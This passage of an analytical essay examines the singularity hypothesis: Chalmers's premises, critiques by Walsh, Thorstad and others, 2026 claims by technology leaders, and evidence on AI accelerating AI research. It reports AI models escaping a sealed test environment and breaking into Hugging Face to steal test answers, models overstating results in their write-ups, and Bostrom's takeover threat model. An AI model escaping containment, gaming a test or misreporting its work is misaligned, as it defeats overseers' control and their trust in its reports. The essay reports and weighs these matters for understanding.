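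Kurzweil also says that he does not expect any rate of change to become infinite. He uses "singularity" as a metaphor, to convey how hard the change is to comprehend at our present level of intelligence.

Kurzweil reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power in 2023 as in 2005. This supports his general claim that the trend would continue, but his figures also show that the growth rate fell, when it was supposed to rise. The increase comes to about thirteen and a half doublings in eighteen years, or one every sixteen months, which is the figure he now gives. Yearly doubling would have multiplied computing power by 262,144.

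At one doubling every sixteen months, the thirty doublings in the 2005 calculation would take forty years, and the singularity would move to the early 2070s. The date is still 2045 because the target has changed. In 2005 the singularity meant a billionfold increase over all human intelligence. Kurzweil now expects the artificial part of our minds to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part when people first connect to the cloud in the 2030s, and to extend our minds "many millions-fold by 2045". Going from thousands to millions takes ten doublings, or a little over thirteen years at the slower pace.

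## The intelligence explosion as a philosophical argument

Kurzweil's critics mostly attacked his curves, but Good's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on a curve, a predicted date or a forecaster's authority. The philosopher David Chalmers had been interested in the argument since his student days, and an invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York prompted him to restate it. Chalmers (2010) sets it out as numbered premises in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

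Chalmers thought academics had largely ignored the subject. Good was an eminent academic, but his paper attracted little attention, and people later discussed the idea mainly on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops run by the independent Singularity Institute. Chalmers suggests that the idea's "highly speculative flavor" may have put academics off. The AI researcher Toby Walsh gives two more reasons in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016): many of its supporters came from outside AI research, and people had come to associate it with life extension and transhumanism. None of these is a reason to think the argument fails, and both men regretted the neglect.

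### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument then runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

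Chalmers concluded that there would be superintelligence before too long. His argument used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so he committed himself to far less than Kurzweil did. He thought human-level AI more likely than not by 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years. He considered software the main obstacle, so he thought hardware trends were a poor guide.

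Each premise also carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. The definition has to be this narrow because the conclusion would be trivially true if anything that prevented a singularity counted as a defeater. A machine that is unable to design a better one is therefore a counterexample rather than a defeater.

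Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close enough simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to do it faster. Some philosophers, including John Searle, hold that a simulated brain might have no mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, since a machine that acts superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

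The second premise depends on people first building AI with what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation is not obviously extendible either, because a perfect copy of a brain is only as intelligent as the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, because engineers can usually improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer.

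The third premise is Good's explosion. Chalmers supports it with his proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the 49th will be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the machine that started the series. But if the first improvement is 10 per cent, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent and so on, no machine will ever be more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the starting one. Chalmers himself gives these shrinking percentages as an example of how the thesis might fail.

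His evidence for the thesis is thin. He says that a relatively small difference in design ability, such as that between Turing and an average person, seems to determine whether someone designs a computer or nothing of importance. He also requires the thesis to hold only for one kind of machine, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

The argument can also start from any ability that helps a system create successors with more of the same ability, such as programming, so it does not require intelligence to be a single thing. Programming ability would then grow explosively, and so would any other ability that rises with it. Chalmers finds this more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

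Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which machines think faster without thinking better. If computers design their own faster successors, each doubling of speed takes half as long as the one before, so the growth is hyperbolic. The laws of physics would keep the speed finite, but Chalmers sees little reason to think that the human brain is close to the limit.

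Chalmers thought that if anything prevented a singularity, it would most likely be a decision not to build the machines. When he discussed this at West Point, the US military academy, the consensus was that the government would not try to prevent AI, because a foreign power might then get it first.

### The replies

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries on the paper, and Chalmers answered them in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012). By his rough count, about fifteen were favourable or at least sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and seven were wholly sceptical. Of the seven, only three engaged with his premises in detail. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield, for example, objected that intelligence requires understanding and not just information processing. Chalmers replied that his argument would work equally well with "understanding" in place of "intelligence".

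Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, denied the third premise. He pointed out that a series of ever smaller improvements can approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument rules this out by definition, because a machine counts as the next generation only if it improves on its creator by at least a fixed amount. This is correct, but it leaves open whether there will always be a next generation, and McDermott's shrinking improvements are a good reason to doubt that there will. Chalmers's better answer is that more intelligent machines would keep inventing new methods instead of exhausting one.

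The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation that ordinary computers can never create machines of a more powerful class, so AI can never lead to superintelligence (AI++). Chalmers answered that superintelligence doesn't require a more powerful class. Mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the same class, and nobody has shown that Einstein was near the top of it.

The economist Robin Hanson objected, unusually, that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting. He argued that IQ scores already rise by about three points a decade and culture develops too, so humanity would reach superintelligence anyway. Chalmers calculated that three points a decade comes to 90 points in 300 years, which might produce people who count as AI+ but not a gap like the one between a person and a mouse.

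Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom challenged the evolutionary argument for the first premise. Intelligent beings can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, even if this almost never happens. We can therefore infer little from its evolution here about how hard it is to evolve, or whether engineers could repeat it. In response, Chalmers agreed that the evolutionary argument should play a secondary role and relied mainly on brain simulation.

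The philosopher Daniel Dennett's only concrete objection was that any measure of intelligence devised by humans would be biased towards humans. Chalmers replied that such a measure would still capture something humans care about. Dennett also offered seven explanations, including faith, fame and Freud, for Chalmers's views on consciousness rather than the singularity. Chalmers called these explanations "hopeless".

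Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 had focused on the proportionality thesis, since he thought the argument might largely depend on it. The sharpest test of it in his reply came from a teacher who attended one of his talks. If people could train a "superteacher" who was better than any existing teacher, the superteacher could train an even better one, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. This reasoning has the same form as Good's, but it is hard to believe. Chalmers suspects that a teacher who is 10 per cent better does not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and that the human brain limits what teaching can achieve. Defenders of the intelligence explosion have to show that designing machines is different from teaching in this respect.

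### Bostrom and the expert surveys

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom dropped the word "singularity" and made the intelligence explosion a respectable subject for many people who disliked the term. Fisher and Severini report that he openly rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments, and they list him among the critics who accused Kurzweil of reasoning religiously.

Bostrom's book is mainly about danger. As *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) reconstructs his argument, a system far more intelligent than its rivals would be able to take over the world, and an intelligence explosion is the likely way for a system to get that far ahead. He replaces the proportionality thesis with a formula in which the rate at which intelligence grows equals the design effort applied to it ("optimization power") divided by the effort needed for each further unit ("recalcitrance").

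If the machines do the designing, effort rises in proportion to their intelligence. Intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance is constant, and hyperbolically if recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence. In Bostrom's example of hyperbolic growth, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

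Bostrom used surveys of experts to estimate when machines will reach the human level, because this fraction does not give a date. He concluded that machines would probably reach it by the middle of the century, and that superintelligence might follow soon after.

Fisher and Severini think the surveys reintroduced the older belief. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to transform society, and sceptics. Strong transformationalists, such as Vinge and Kurzweil, think the transformation is inevitable. Weak ones, such as Bostrom, think it is only likely. Weak sceptics also fit curves to history but choose different curves. Modis, for example, used an S-curve to predict that internet use would level off at about 72 per cent (it is now about 92 per cent in the United States). Strong sceptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, think nobody can usefully make such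 long-range predictions.

Fisher and Severini argue that singularitarian ideas were so common among AI researchers that the experts' predicted dates probably came from those ideas, and that polling made the dates look scientific. They note that in one of Bostrom's polls, only 31 per cent of the people approached replied, and about 68 per cent of those who did came from conferences run by the pollsters.

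The pollsters also questioned a separate group of the most-cited AI researchers, whose median answers were a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2050 and a 90 per cent chance by 2070. This group was small, but its median answer also points to Bostrom's mid-century date, without relying on the conference-goers. In another poll in 2016, the median researcher gave a 50 per cent chance within 40 years, though the answers depended somewhat on the wording of the question.

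The low response rate is a more serious problem. Only 31 per cent of the people approached replied, and half of those thought human-level AI at least an even bet by the median date. If everyone who didn't reply was a sceptic, fewer than one in six of the people approached held that view. Nothing suggests that the people who didn't reply were all sceptics, but people who find the question silly are less likely to answer it.

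Fisher and Severini offer no evidence about how any of the experts arrived at their dates. If researchers had simply absorbed the belief in a singularity, one would expect them to accept its central claim too, and most do not. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a later survey in which the median researcher gave only a 20 per cent chance of explosive growth within two years of human-level AI, and adds that answers to such questions have stayed fairly stable over time. The surveys support Chalmers's first premise much more than a rapid version of his third.

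### Superhuman machines without a runaway

Walsh is a useful opponent because he accepts something close to Chalmers's first two premises, since in 2016 he expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. He denies only that a runaway will follow. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who had made nearly all the same arguments a year earlier, replied to Walsh, and partly to his own earlier arguments, in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017).

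| Walsh's argument | What he denies | Yampolskiy's reply |
|---|---|---|
| A dog that thinks faster still can't play chess | That speed adds intelligence (the speed explosion, not one of the three premises) | Nobody has tried it with a simulated dog |
| Human intelligence is not a special threshold | Premise 3: that passing the human level starts a runaway | It may be special, because a person with unlimited time and paper could compute whatever a computer can |
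| Skill at a task is not skill at improving oneself | The ease of extension behind premise 2, and proportionality in premise 3 | A machine better than people at everything would be better at AI research too |
| Improvements get smaller | Premise 3: proportionality | Shrinking improvements can still add up without limit |
| Physics and complexity may limit intelligence | Premise 3: that there is enough room above us | The limits may be too far away to matter |
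| No machine can solve undecidable problems | Premise 3, if superintelligence has to solve them | It does not have to |

Both men regard the third argument as one of the strongest. Walsh observed that neural networks had become much better at recognising speech but no better at improving neural networks, which human researchers still had to do. By 2026 AI systems did a good deal of that research, so the example is dated, but the distinction between doing a task well and improving the system that does it still holds. Yampolskiy's reply is too quick because he assumes a machine that is better than people at everything. Walsh could accept that a machine might surpass us at most things and still be mediocre at designing its successor.

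Yampolskiy's answer on diminishing returns is true but doesn't help him much. He gives the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., which grows beyond any number, but very slowly. If each term were the improvement made by one generation of machines, the total would pass 10 after 12,367 generations and 100 after about 10^43. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the exact conditions for a literal singularity. The improvements must add up to infinity, and the times between generations must add up to a finite total. Yampolskiy's series meets the first condition, but the second requires the time between generations to shrink quickly enough.

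### Thorstad and the cost of each doubling

The philosopher David Thorstad finally gave the growth assumption the attention Chalmers had wanted. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes the third premise. He thinks sustained explosive growth is an extraordinary claim and that its supporters have not produced the extraordinary evidence it needs.

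Thorstad says Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person shows at most that proportionality held at one moment, the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The example also confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but did not design computers.

His main objection is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty new drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the chip industry kept up with Moore's law only by increasing its research effort eighteenfold. This is a serious problem for Bostrom, who used Moore's law as an example of rapid progress from roughly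 constant effort.

But diminishing returns do not rule out an explosion, because more intelligent machines would also do more research. The table shows what happens if a machine's research output doubles whenever its intelligence does, and the first doubling takes twelve months.

| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | Months taken by the first four doublings | Long-run result |
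|---|---|---|
| The same | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | Infinite after 24 months |
| 1.5 times as much | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 | Infinite after 48 months |
| Twice as much | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Exponential growth |
| Three times as much | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 | Growth slows down |

In the second row, the explosion happens even though ideas get harder to find throughout. Thorstad's own figures for chips fall well inside the explosive range. Research effort rose eighteenfold over 43 years while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, so each doubling took only about 14 per cent more research than the last. If doubling the hardware raised the machines' research output by more than that, their output would grow faster than the research needed for each new doubling.

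So a lot depends on how much cleverer a machine gets when its hardware improves, and Thorstad has a better argument on this point. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad adds that exponential inputs have brought linear gains in Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs, as well as in computer chess.

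Chess and Go are weaker evidence than they look, because players' strength is measured in Elo points, which are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in points is an exponential rise in the odds. Chalmers and Walsh had both warned that growth can look explosive on one scale and steady on another. Thorstad can fairly answer that his opponents should name a measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially and also predicts the ability to design machines.

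Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest cannot be sped up, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Building factories and generating electricity take time however clever the designers are. Economists ask whether extra thinking can substitute for chips when AI researchers have too few for their experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that if it can do so easily, an explosion from better software alone is possible. If not, the fixed supply of chips prevents one, unless each advance speeds up later progress so much that human researchers could have set off the explosion without AI.

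*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reaches a similar condition by another route. The returns to research must exceed a threshold, and whether they do depends on the slower of two processes, the growth of effective computing power and the decline in the share of research tasks that only humans can perform. It is still uncertain whether real returns are high enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls the best study of software research inconclusive, but says the study's estimates leave room for hyperbolic growth.

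The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, replied to Thorstad in a paper announced in the forum post *rebooting the singularity* (2025). They use evidence about progress in machine learning to defend a strong version of the hypothesis, and say that a weak version is much easier to support and nearly as worrying for safety. A reader of the post doubted their assumption that twice as many AI researchers would do twice as much research, since the researchers would all be copies with the same blind spots. Kirk-Giannini asked the reader to imagine copying Ava, a talented engineer. The copies could retrain and develop different ideas, whereas a company that kept hiring would have to settle for less and less able people. The reader thought that a few Avas would be fine but that a whole company of them would be a "groupthink factory".

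The retreat to a weaker version is reasonable, because Thorstad's target is more extreme than Chalmers's third premise. Thorstad observes that even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and he considers exponential growth often too slow to be an explosion. But Chalmers only asked for superintelligence within decades of AI+, and a thousandfold increase in twenty years would probably be enough. Thorstad's evidence counts heavily against Bostrom's eighteen months. To refute Chalmers, he also has to show that growth would slow before the machines were far more intelligent than us, and his case for that is less complete.

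## The claim that the singularity has already begun

Good, Vinge, Kurzweil and Chalmers all put the singularity in the future. In 2026 several leaders of technology companies announced that it had started. Most of them meant a slower process than the older writers did, one that people can live through for years while daily life looks much the same. Critics replied that this isn't what the word means, and they are right under some of the older definitions but not all.

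### Singularities that are already over

The idea that people have already lived through a singularity predates the current AI boom. In a 2010 blog post, the statistician Cosma Shalizi wrote that the singularity had happened, that we call it the industrial revolution, and that it was over by the end of 1918. He said it had the features that enthusiasts expect, including technological growth too unpredictable to extrapolate, a disorienting change in how people live, and vast, inhuman, ever-expanding systems that process information, which he identified as markets and bureaucracies. Shalizi was partly joking, but the industrial revolution fits the 2012 definition used by Eden and colleagues, which requires only acceleration and a break in history.

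Robin Hanson had made a more quantitative case two years earlier. He estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, about every 900 years under farming, and about every 15 years under industry. Each change multiplied the growth rate by 60 or more, and took less time than the economy had previously needed to double. Hanson called these changes singularities. Another jump of the same size would make the economy double every few weeks or months.

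Neither man's singularity required thinking machines, and people lived through both and later wrote economic histories of them. This makes the claim that we are in a singularity now less strange, but Hanson's figures set a demanding standard for it.

### What the speakers said

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gave the longest account of the gradual view in *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025). He wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He expected the 2030s to be wildly different from any earlier period, though people would still love their families and swim in lakes. New abilities would amaze people briefly and then become routine. He predicted that systems capable of new insights would arrive in 2026, which they did, and that robots able to do real-world tasks might arrive in 2027.

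Vinge compared the singularity to a black hole because nobody can see past an event horizon. Altman uses the same comparison, yet he describes life on the far side in some detail. He also calls progress "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Like Kurzweil's knee of the curve, this description fits every point on an exponential, so it can't show that the singularity began in 2025 rather than 1925.

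In his account, the present is different because researchers can use AI to do AI research faster. He called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from a system rewriting its own code without human help. In *Thanks For the Memos*, a blogger welcomed the essay but objected to its reassuring tone, because he thought things would turn out badly by default.

A year later Altman left out the qualifications. "We're now, like, in the singularity," he said in an episode of the podcast *Relentless* released on 25 July 2026. In the remarks quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), he says he has waited for this all his life but doesn't say what "this" is. ABC News took him to mean that AI can now improve itself. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) more plausibly read the remark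 in light of the earlier essay, as describing a transformation that begins while people are still in control.

Elon Musk had used the slogan before Altman. According to Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, Musk said in January that "we have entered the singularity". On 22 July he posted "We are in the Singularity" on X. Some reports present this post as agreement with Altman, but Musk wrote it three days before the podcast came out.

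Musk was responding to a post about recent advances, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed environment during a security test and broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI had lowered the models' safeguards for the test.

Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, made the weaker claim that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity". Shivam reports in *AI singularity explained* that he said this after Google's developer conference on 20 May, while Kahn places the remark on a Stanford University podcast, so he may have used the phrase more than once. Shivam adds that Hassabis called the progress of current AI agents a dress rehearsal, so he is not among those who think the singularity itself has begun.

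In a letter to investors on 19 August, the payments company Stripe (2026) called the singularity a "fuzzy and perhaps already overworked term", but said it had decided that the singularity began on 1 January. Its founders, Patrick and John Collison, had been saying so for months. In Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*, Patrick Collison recalls opening the event on "day 119 of the singularity", which would be 29 April. The founders meant that they had seen a large inflection in long-run trends, such as the rate at which people start new firms.

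Some evidence supports the inflection. Stripe told Kahn that new sign-ups had risen by 50 per cent in a year, its biggest jump ever, and that incorporations through its own service had more than doubled. Stripe may simply have been winning customers from its rivals, but an analysis of US census data by the Nasdaq Economic Institute also found a 20 per cent rise in one-person firms since 2025, while the number of larger firms being formed stayed roughly flat. All these figures could still reflect only a boom in self-employment. The newsletter ftav, in *the silicon god delusion*, joked that a chief executive who talked like this would once have needed a priest and a doctor. It also complained, fairly, that the founders state vague ideas as if they were axioms.

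Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told an audience at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October that the singularity had begun that year. He gave the clearest definition in issue 480 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, where he describes the singularity as the period when science and technology advance faster than "we humans can parse out and make sense of" the results. He quoted Vinge in the speech, but his definition requires less than Vinge's. Clark's singularity can begin before any machine is more intelligent than people in general, and before machines can build their own successors. He thinks full recursive self-improvement will probably become possible in 2027, though he earlier thought 2028 more likely.

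His definition compares two rates. No one person has been able to keep up with all of science for a long time, so the definition has to be about experts keeping up with their own fields. His best case is mathematics. In October OpenAI put 722 AI-generated papers online, dealing with more than 370 outstanding problems, and Kahn reports that mathematicians may need months or even years to work through them.

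But human experts can still understand individual AI results. In November an AI system at the company Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture about quantum computing, which had been open since 2008. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people it is named after, reported the same month that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. Outside mathematics, progress often depends on slow physical work, and Clark himself warned that proposing large numbers of drugs is of little use if people can test only a handful.

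Clark also presented Anthropic's modelling of a scenario in which capable, autonomous AI spreads quickly and US output reaches $44 trillion by 2030. Output was a little over $30 trillion in 2025, so it would have to grow by about 7 or 8 per cent a year. That would be exceptionally fast for a rich country, but the economy would still take nine or ten years to double. Even Clark's optimistic scenario therefore falls far short of a change of growth mode in Hanson's sense.

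### The replies

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the most direct reply. Asked whether he thought the singularity had arrived, he said "No, and nor does Altman", as TechCentral (2026) reported. He pointed out that Altman expected AI to be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. This is a good argument if the singularity means runaway self-improvement. It doesn't show that Altman was insincere, since he had described a singularity that begins long before that point.

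Roman Yampolskiy answered, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." He was objecting to the looser use of the word, which would include Stripe's version and probably Clark's. He can hardly have been dismissing the whole idea, since he had argued in 2017 that the singularity might be near.

Nick Bostrom was less sure that anyone could tell whether the singularity had begun. He compared it to falling into a large black hole, where a traveller crosses the event horizon without noticing. If he is right, the normality of daily life isn't evidence for or against Altman's claim. Bostrom also gave a more testable reason for doubt. He saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because current systems don't keep learning from experience. In the interview quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he likened them to a brilliant recruit who is always on the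 first day of the job.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, called talk of the singularity and of conscious AI speculative and "made up". Shivam lists him among those who had declared the singularity, because Huang said in March that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had effectively arrived. But AGI usually means machines at about the human level, which is only the first step in Chalmers's argument. Huang could consistently believe that this step had happened and that the later steps were speculative.

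Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI companies, mixed argument with mockery, saying that Altman was "simply aping Elon". In 2026 Musk did use the phrase first, but Altman had written in June 2025 that we were past the event horizon. Where Altman got the phrase also has no bearing on whether it is true.

Marcus mainly argued that none of the speakers had defined what they meant. This was a fair criticism of Musk's posts and Altman's podcast remark, but somewhat unfair to Altman's essay. It doesn't apply to Clark, who later gave a definition. Marcus also argued that none of the expected signs had appeared. There was no age of abundance, and employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI were quietly hiring people again. These facts count against versions of the claim that include abundance, such as Musk's, but an explosion in research could begin well before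 it affected how many people companies employed.

Marcus added that people can still shut AI off but don't, mainly "because of greed". This is close to Vinge's view that competition would make the singularity impossible to stop even if everyone could see the danger. More than 1,100 researchers at the leading AI companies made a related point in July, when they asked governments to prepare ways of slowing development. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

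The Hugging Face break-in divided people in a similar way. James Barrat, who has written for years about the dangers of AI, agreed with Altman and said the incident showed that AI had "slipped from our control". Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, answered that the models had not set their own goals and could not sustain themselves. They were trying to get a good score on a test that people had given them. Jackson was right about the goals, but human control was weak. According to TechCentral, nobody intervened for a week because nobody knew whose agent it was. The incident shows that people can lose track of an AI system for several days, which falls well short of machines designing their successors.

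The term "singularity" has never had one agreed meaning, and Vinge's paper allowed for a singularity caused by improved human brains. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, writing for the University of Sydney, nevertheless said that the term "has a precise meaning", which is that machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and repeatedly improves itself. The Week reports that they also say there is "no single ladder" for humans and machines to climb. If so, it is hard to see how anyone could establish that machines had passed us, as the first half of their definition requires.

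Hoque makes fun of Altman in the title of *Frankenstein has left the laboratory, says the man selling Frankensteins*, but then sensibly asks whether the self-reinforcing cycle has begun. TechCentral asked two South African experts whether the singularity had started. Both treated recursive self-improvement as the test but reached different conclusions. Steven Boykey Sidley, a technology investor, said that it had, because the next Claude "will be designed and written by" Claude. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist, would not confidently say so. Sidley was making a forecast, and most of the evidence about what AI was actually contributing came over the next few months.

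### How much AI research AI was doing

The best public evidence comes from the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models. They compared how quickly the models' scores on a combined index of benchmarks rose before and after October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the models gained in one year about what would have taken two at the earlier rate.

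METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considered this figure very uncertain. If the figure is right, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help.

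So AI was speeding up the creation of better AI, but mainly as an assistant to people. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said METR had concluded that AI working alone could not yet make the most important contributions to training models. He said METR also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

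There are several reasons to be careful with METR's estimate. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later one look fast. Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the removal by saying that the details could show other companies how to go faster. That may be a good reason, but the removal leaves everyone else relying on METR's judgement. Rosman had warned in the summer that the companies would hold most of the evidence.

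Other figures were more dramatic. Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that AI made them about twelve times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Anthropic also reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, pointed out that this did not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. He still calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, if the code was as good and as concise as before, though some of his colleagues disagreed.

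Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met if the speed-up is either observed or expected. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic agreed, in an amended S-1 (the document a company files before selling shares to the public), that it had met the threshold. It said that the decision was "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The filing is evidence that Anthropic took the prospect seriously enough to tell investors, but it is not an admission that a runaway was under way.

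OpenAI's figures are similarly mixed. The company said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that agents still rarely did high-level planning. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents could complete 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users, and OpenAI concluded that humans were "still central".

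Tests of harder research gave less impressive results. The research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, October 2026). Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method.

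Kirgis, Schwartz, Rabanser and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, had tried something similar in the summer. They gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, six days and a generous budget. The papers' original authors reviewed the two papers the agents produced and rejected both. The agents proposed some impressive ideas but dropped them after testing them on poor or made-up data, and they stopped with more than half of their budget unspent. The reviewers knew that the papers came from AI and may have preferred their own approach, but that would not explain the unspent budget.

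Clark describes contrary evidence from a benchmark called TasteVal, in which models design experiments for a given AI research problem and interpret the results. The best model significantly outperformed human experts at about a thirtieth of the cost, and the models' ability had been doubling every three months. The obvious difference from the earlier evidence is that TasteVal's designers had chosen the problem. By late 2026 AI seems to have been very good at answering a well-posed research question, but much less reliable at finding one or judging when to give up on an idea.

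### Which definitions the evidence meets

| Definition | What it requires | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's gradual process | AI speeds up the research that produces better AI | Met |
| Stripe's inflection | A large change in long-run trends | Met for new firms, on less than a year of data |
| Clark's outpaced humans | Science advances faster than people can make sense of it | Met in parts of mathematics |
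| Hanson's growth mode | The economy grows at least 60 times faster | Not met |
| Good's intelligence explosion | Machines design better machines in a runaway | Not met |
| Vinge's singularity | Greater-than-human intelligence drives change beyond prediction | Not met, except perhaps in a few fields |
| Kurzweil's merger | Machines expand human minds millions of times over | Not met |

The evidence meets only the least demanding definitions of the singularity. Altman's is especially easy to meet, because he never said how much faster research would have to become.

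The same thing has happened to "recursive self-improvement". OpenAI now uses the term for any process in which AI speeds up the development of later AI, and METR's findings show that this is happening at Anthropic. The Indian Express uses it for a system that designs and builds its own successor with no human intervention, and nobody has shown that such a system exists. Someone who hears that recursive self-improvement has begun can easily understand the claim in the stricter sense, when it is true only in OpenAI's.

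Vinge's condition is hard to judge because the machines' abilities are so uneven. Clark describes TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra first scored in the high eighties, but it flagged some of the official answers as wrong, and when the physicists checked, they found subtle mistakes in their own calculations. The final score was 49 out of 50. Yet the same model scored 54 per cent, against 93 for people, on Humanity's Sixth Sense, a test of inferring what a picture or video implies, such as whether a bookcase has room for more books. Such a system is superhuman at some kinds of science, but it doesn't yet surpass people at nearly every intellectual task.

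Good's runaway depends on whether progress in AI keeps speeding up research, which can't be determined from METR's figures. Suppose that AI has made research twice as fast and will never make it any faster. Anthropic would then make two years of progress every year, which is rapid but steady. Now suppose that every two years' worth of progress doubles the speed of research again. Growth would then be hyperbolic, and progress would run away within two years. Both cases begin with the same doubling, and METR has measured only that one. It found that AI's contribution had been growing, and it saw no major bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

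## The singularity read as religion

Many critics of the singularity say it is a religious belief in technical language, with uploading in place of resurrection and a superintelligent machine in place of God. These critics don't discuss growth rates or definitions. The best-known version of this criticism is a joke, but philosophers and scholars of religion have made the case in detail.

### "Rapture of the nerds"

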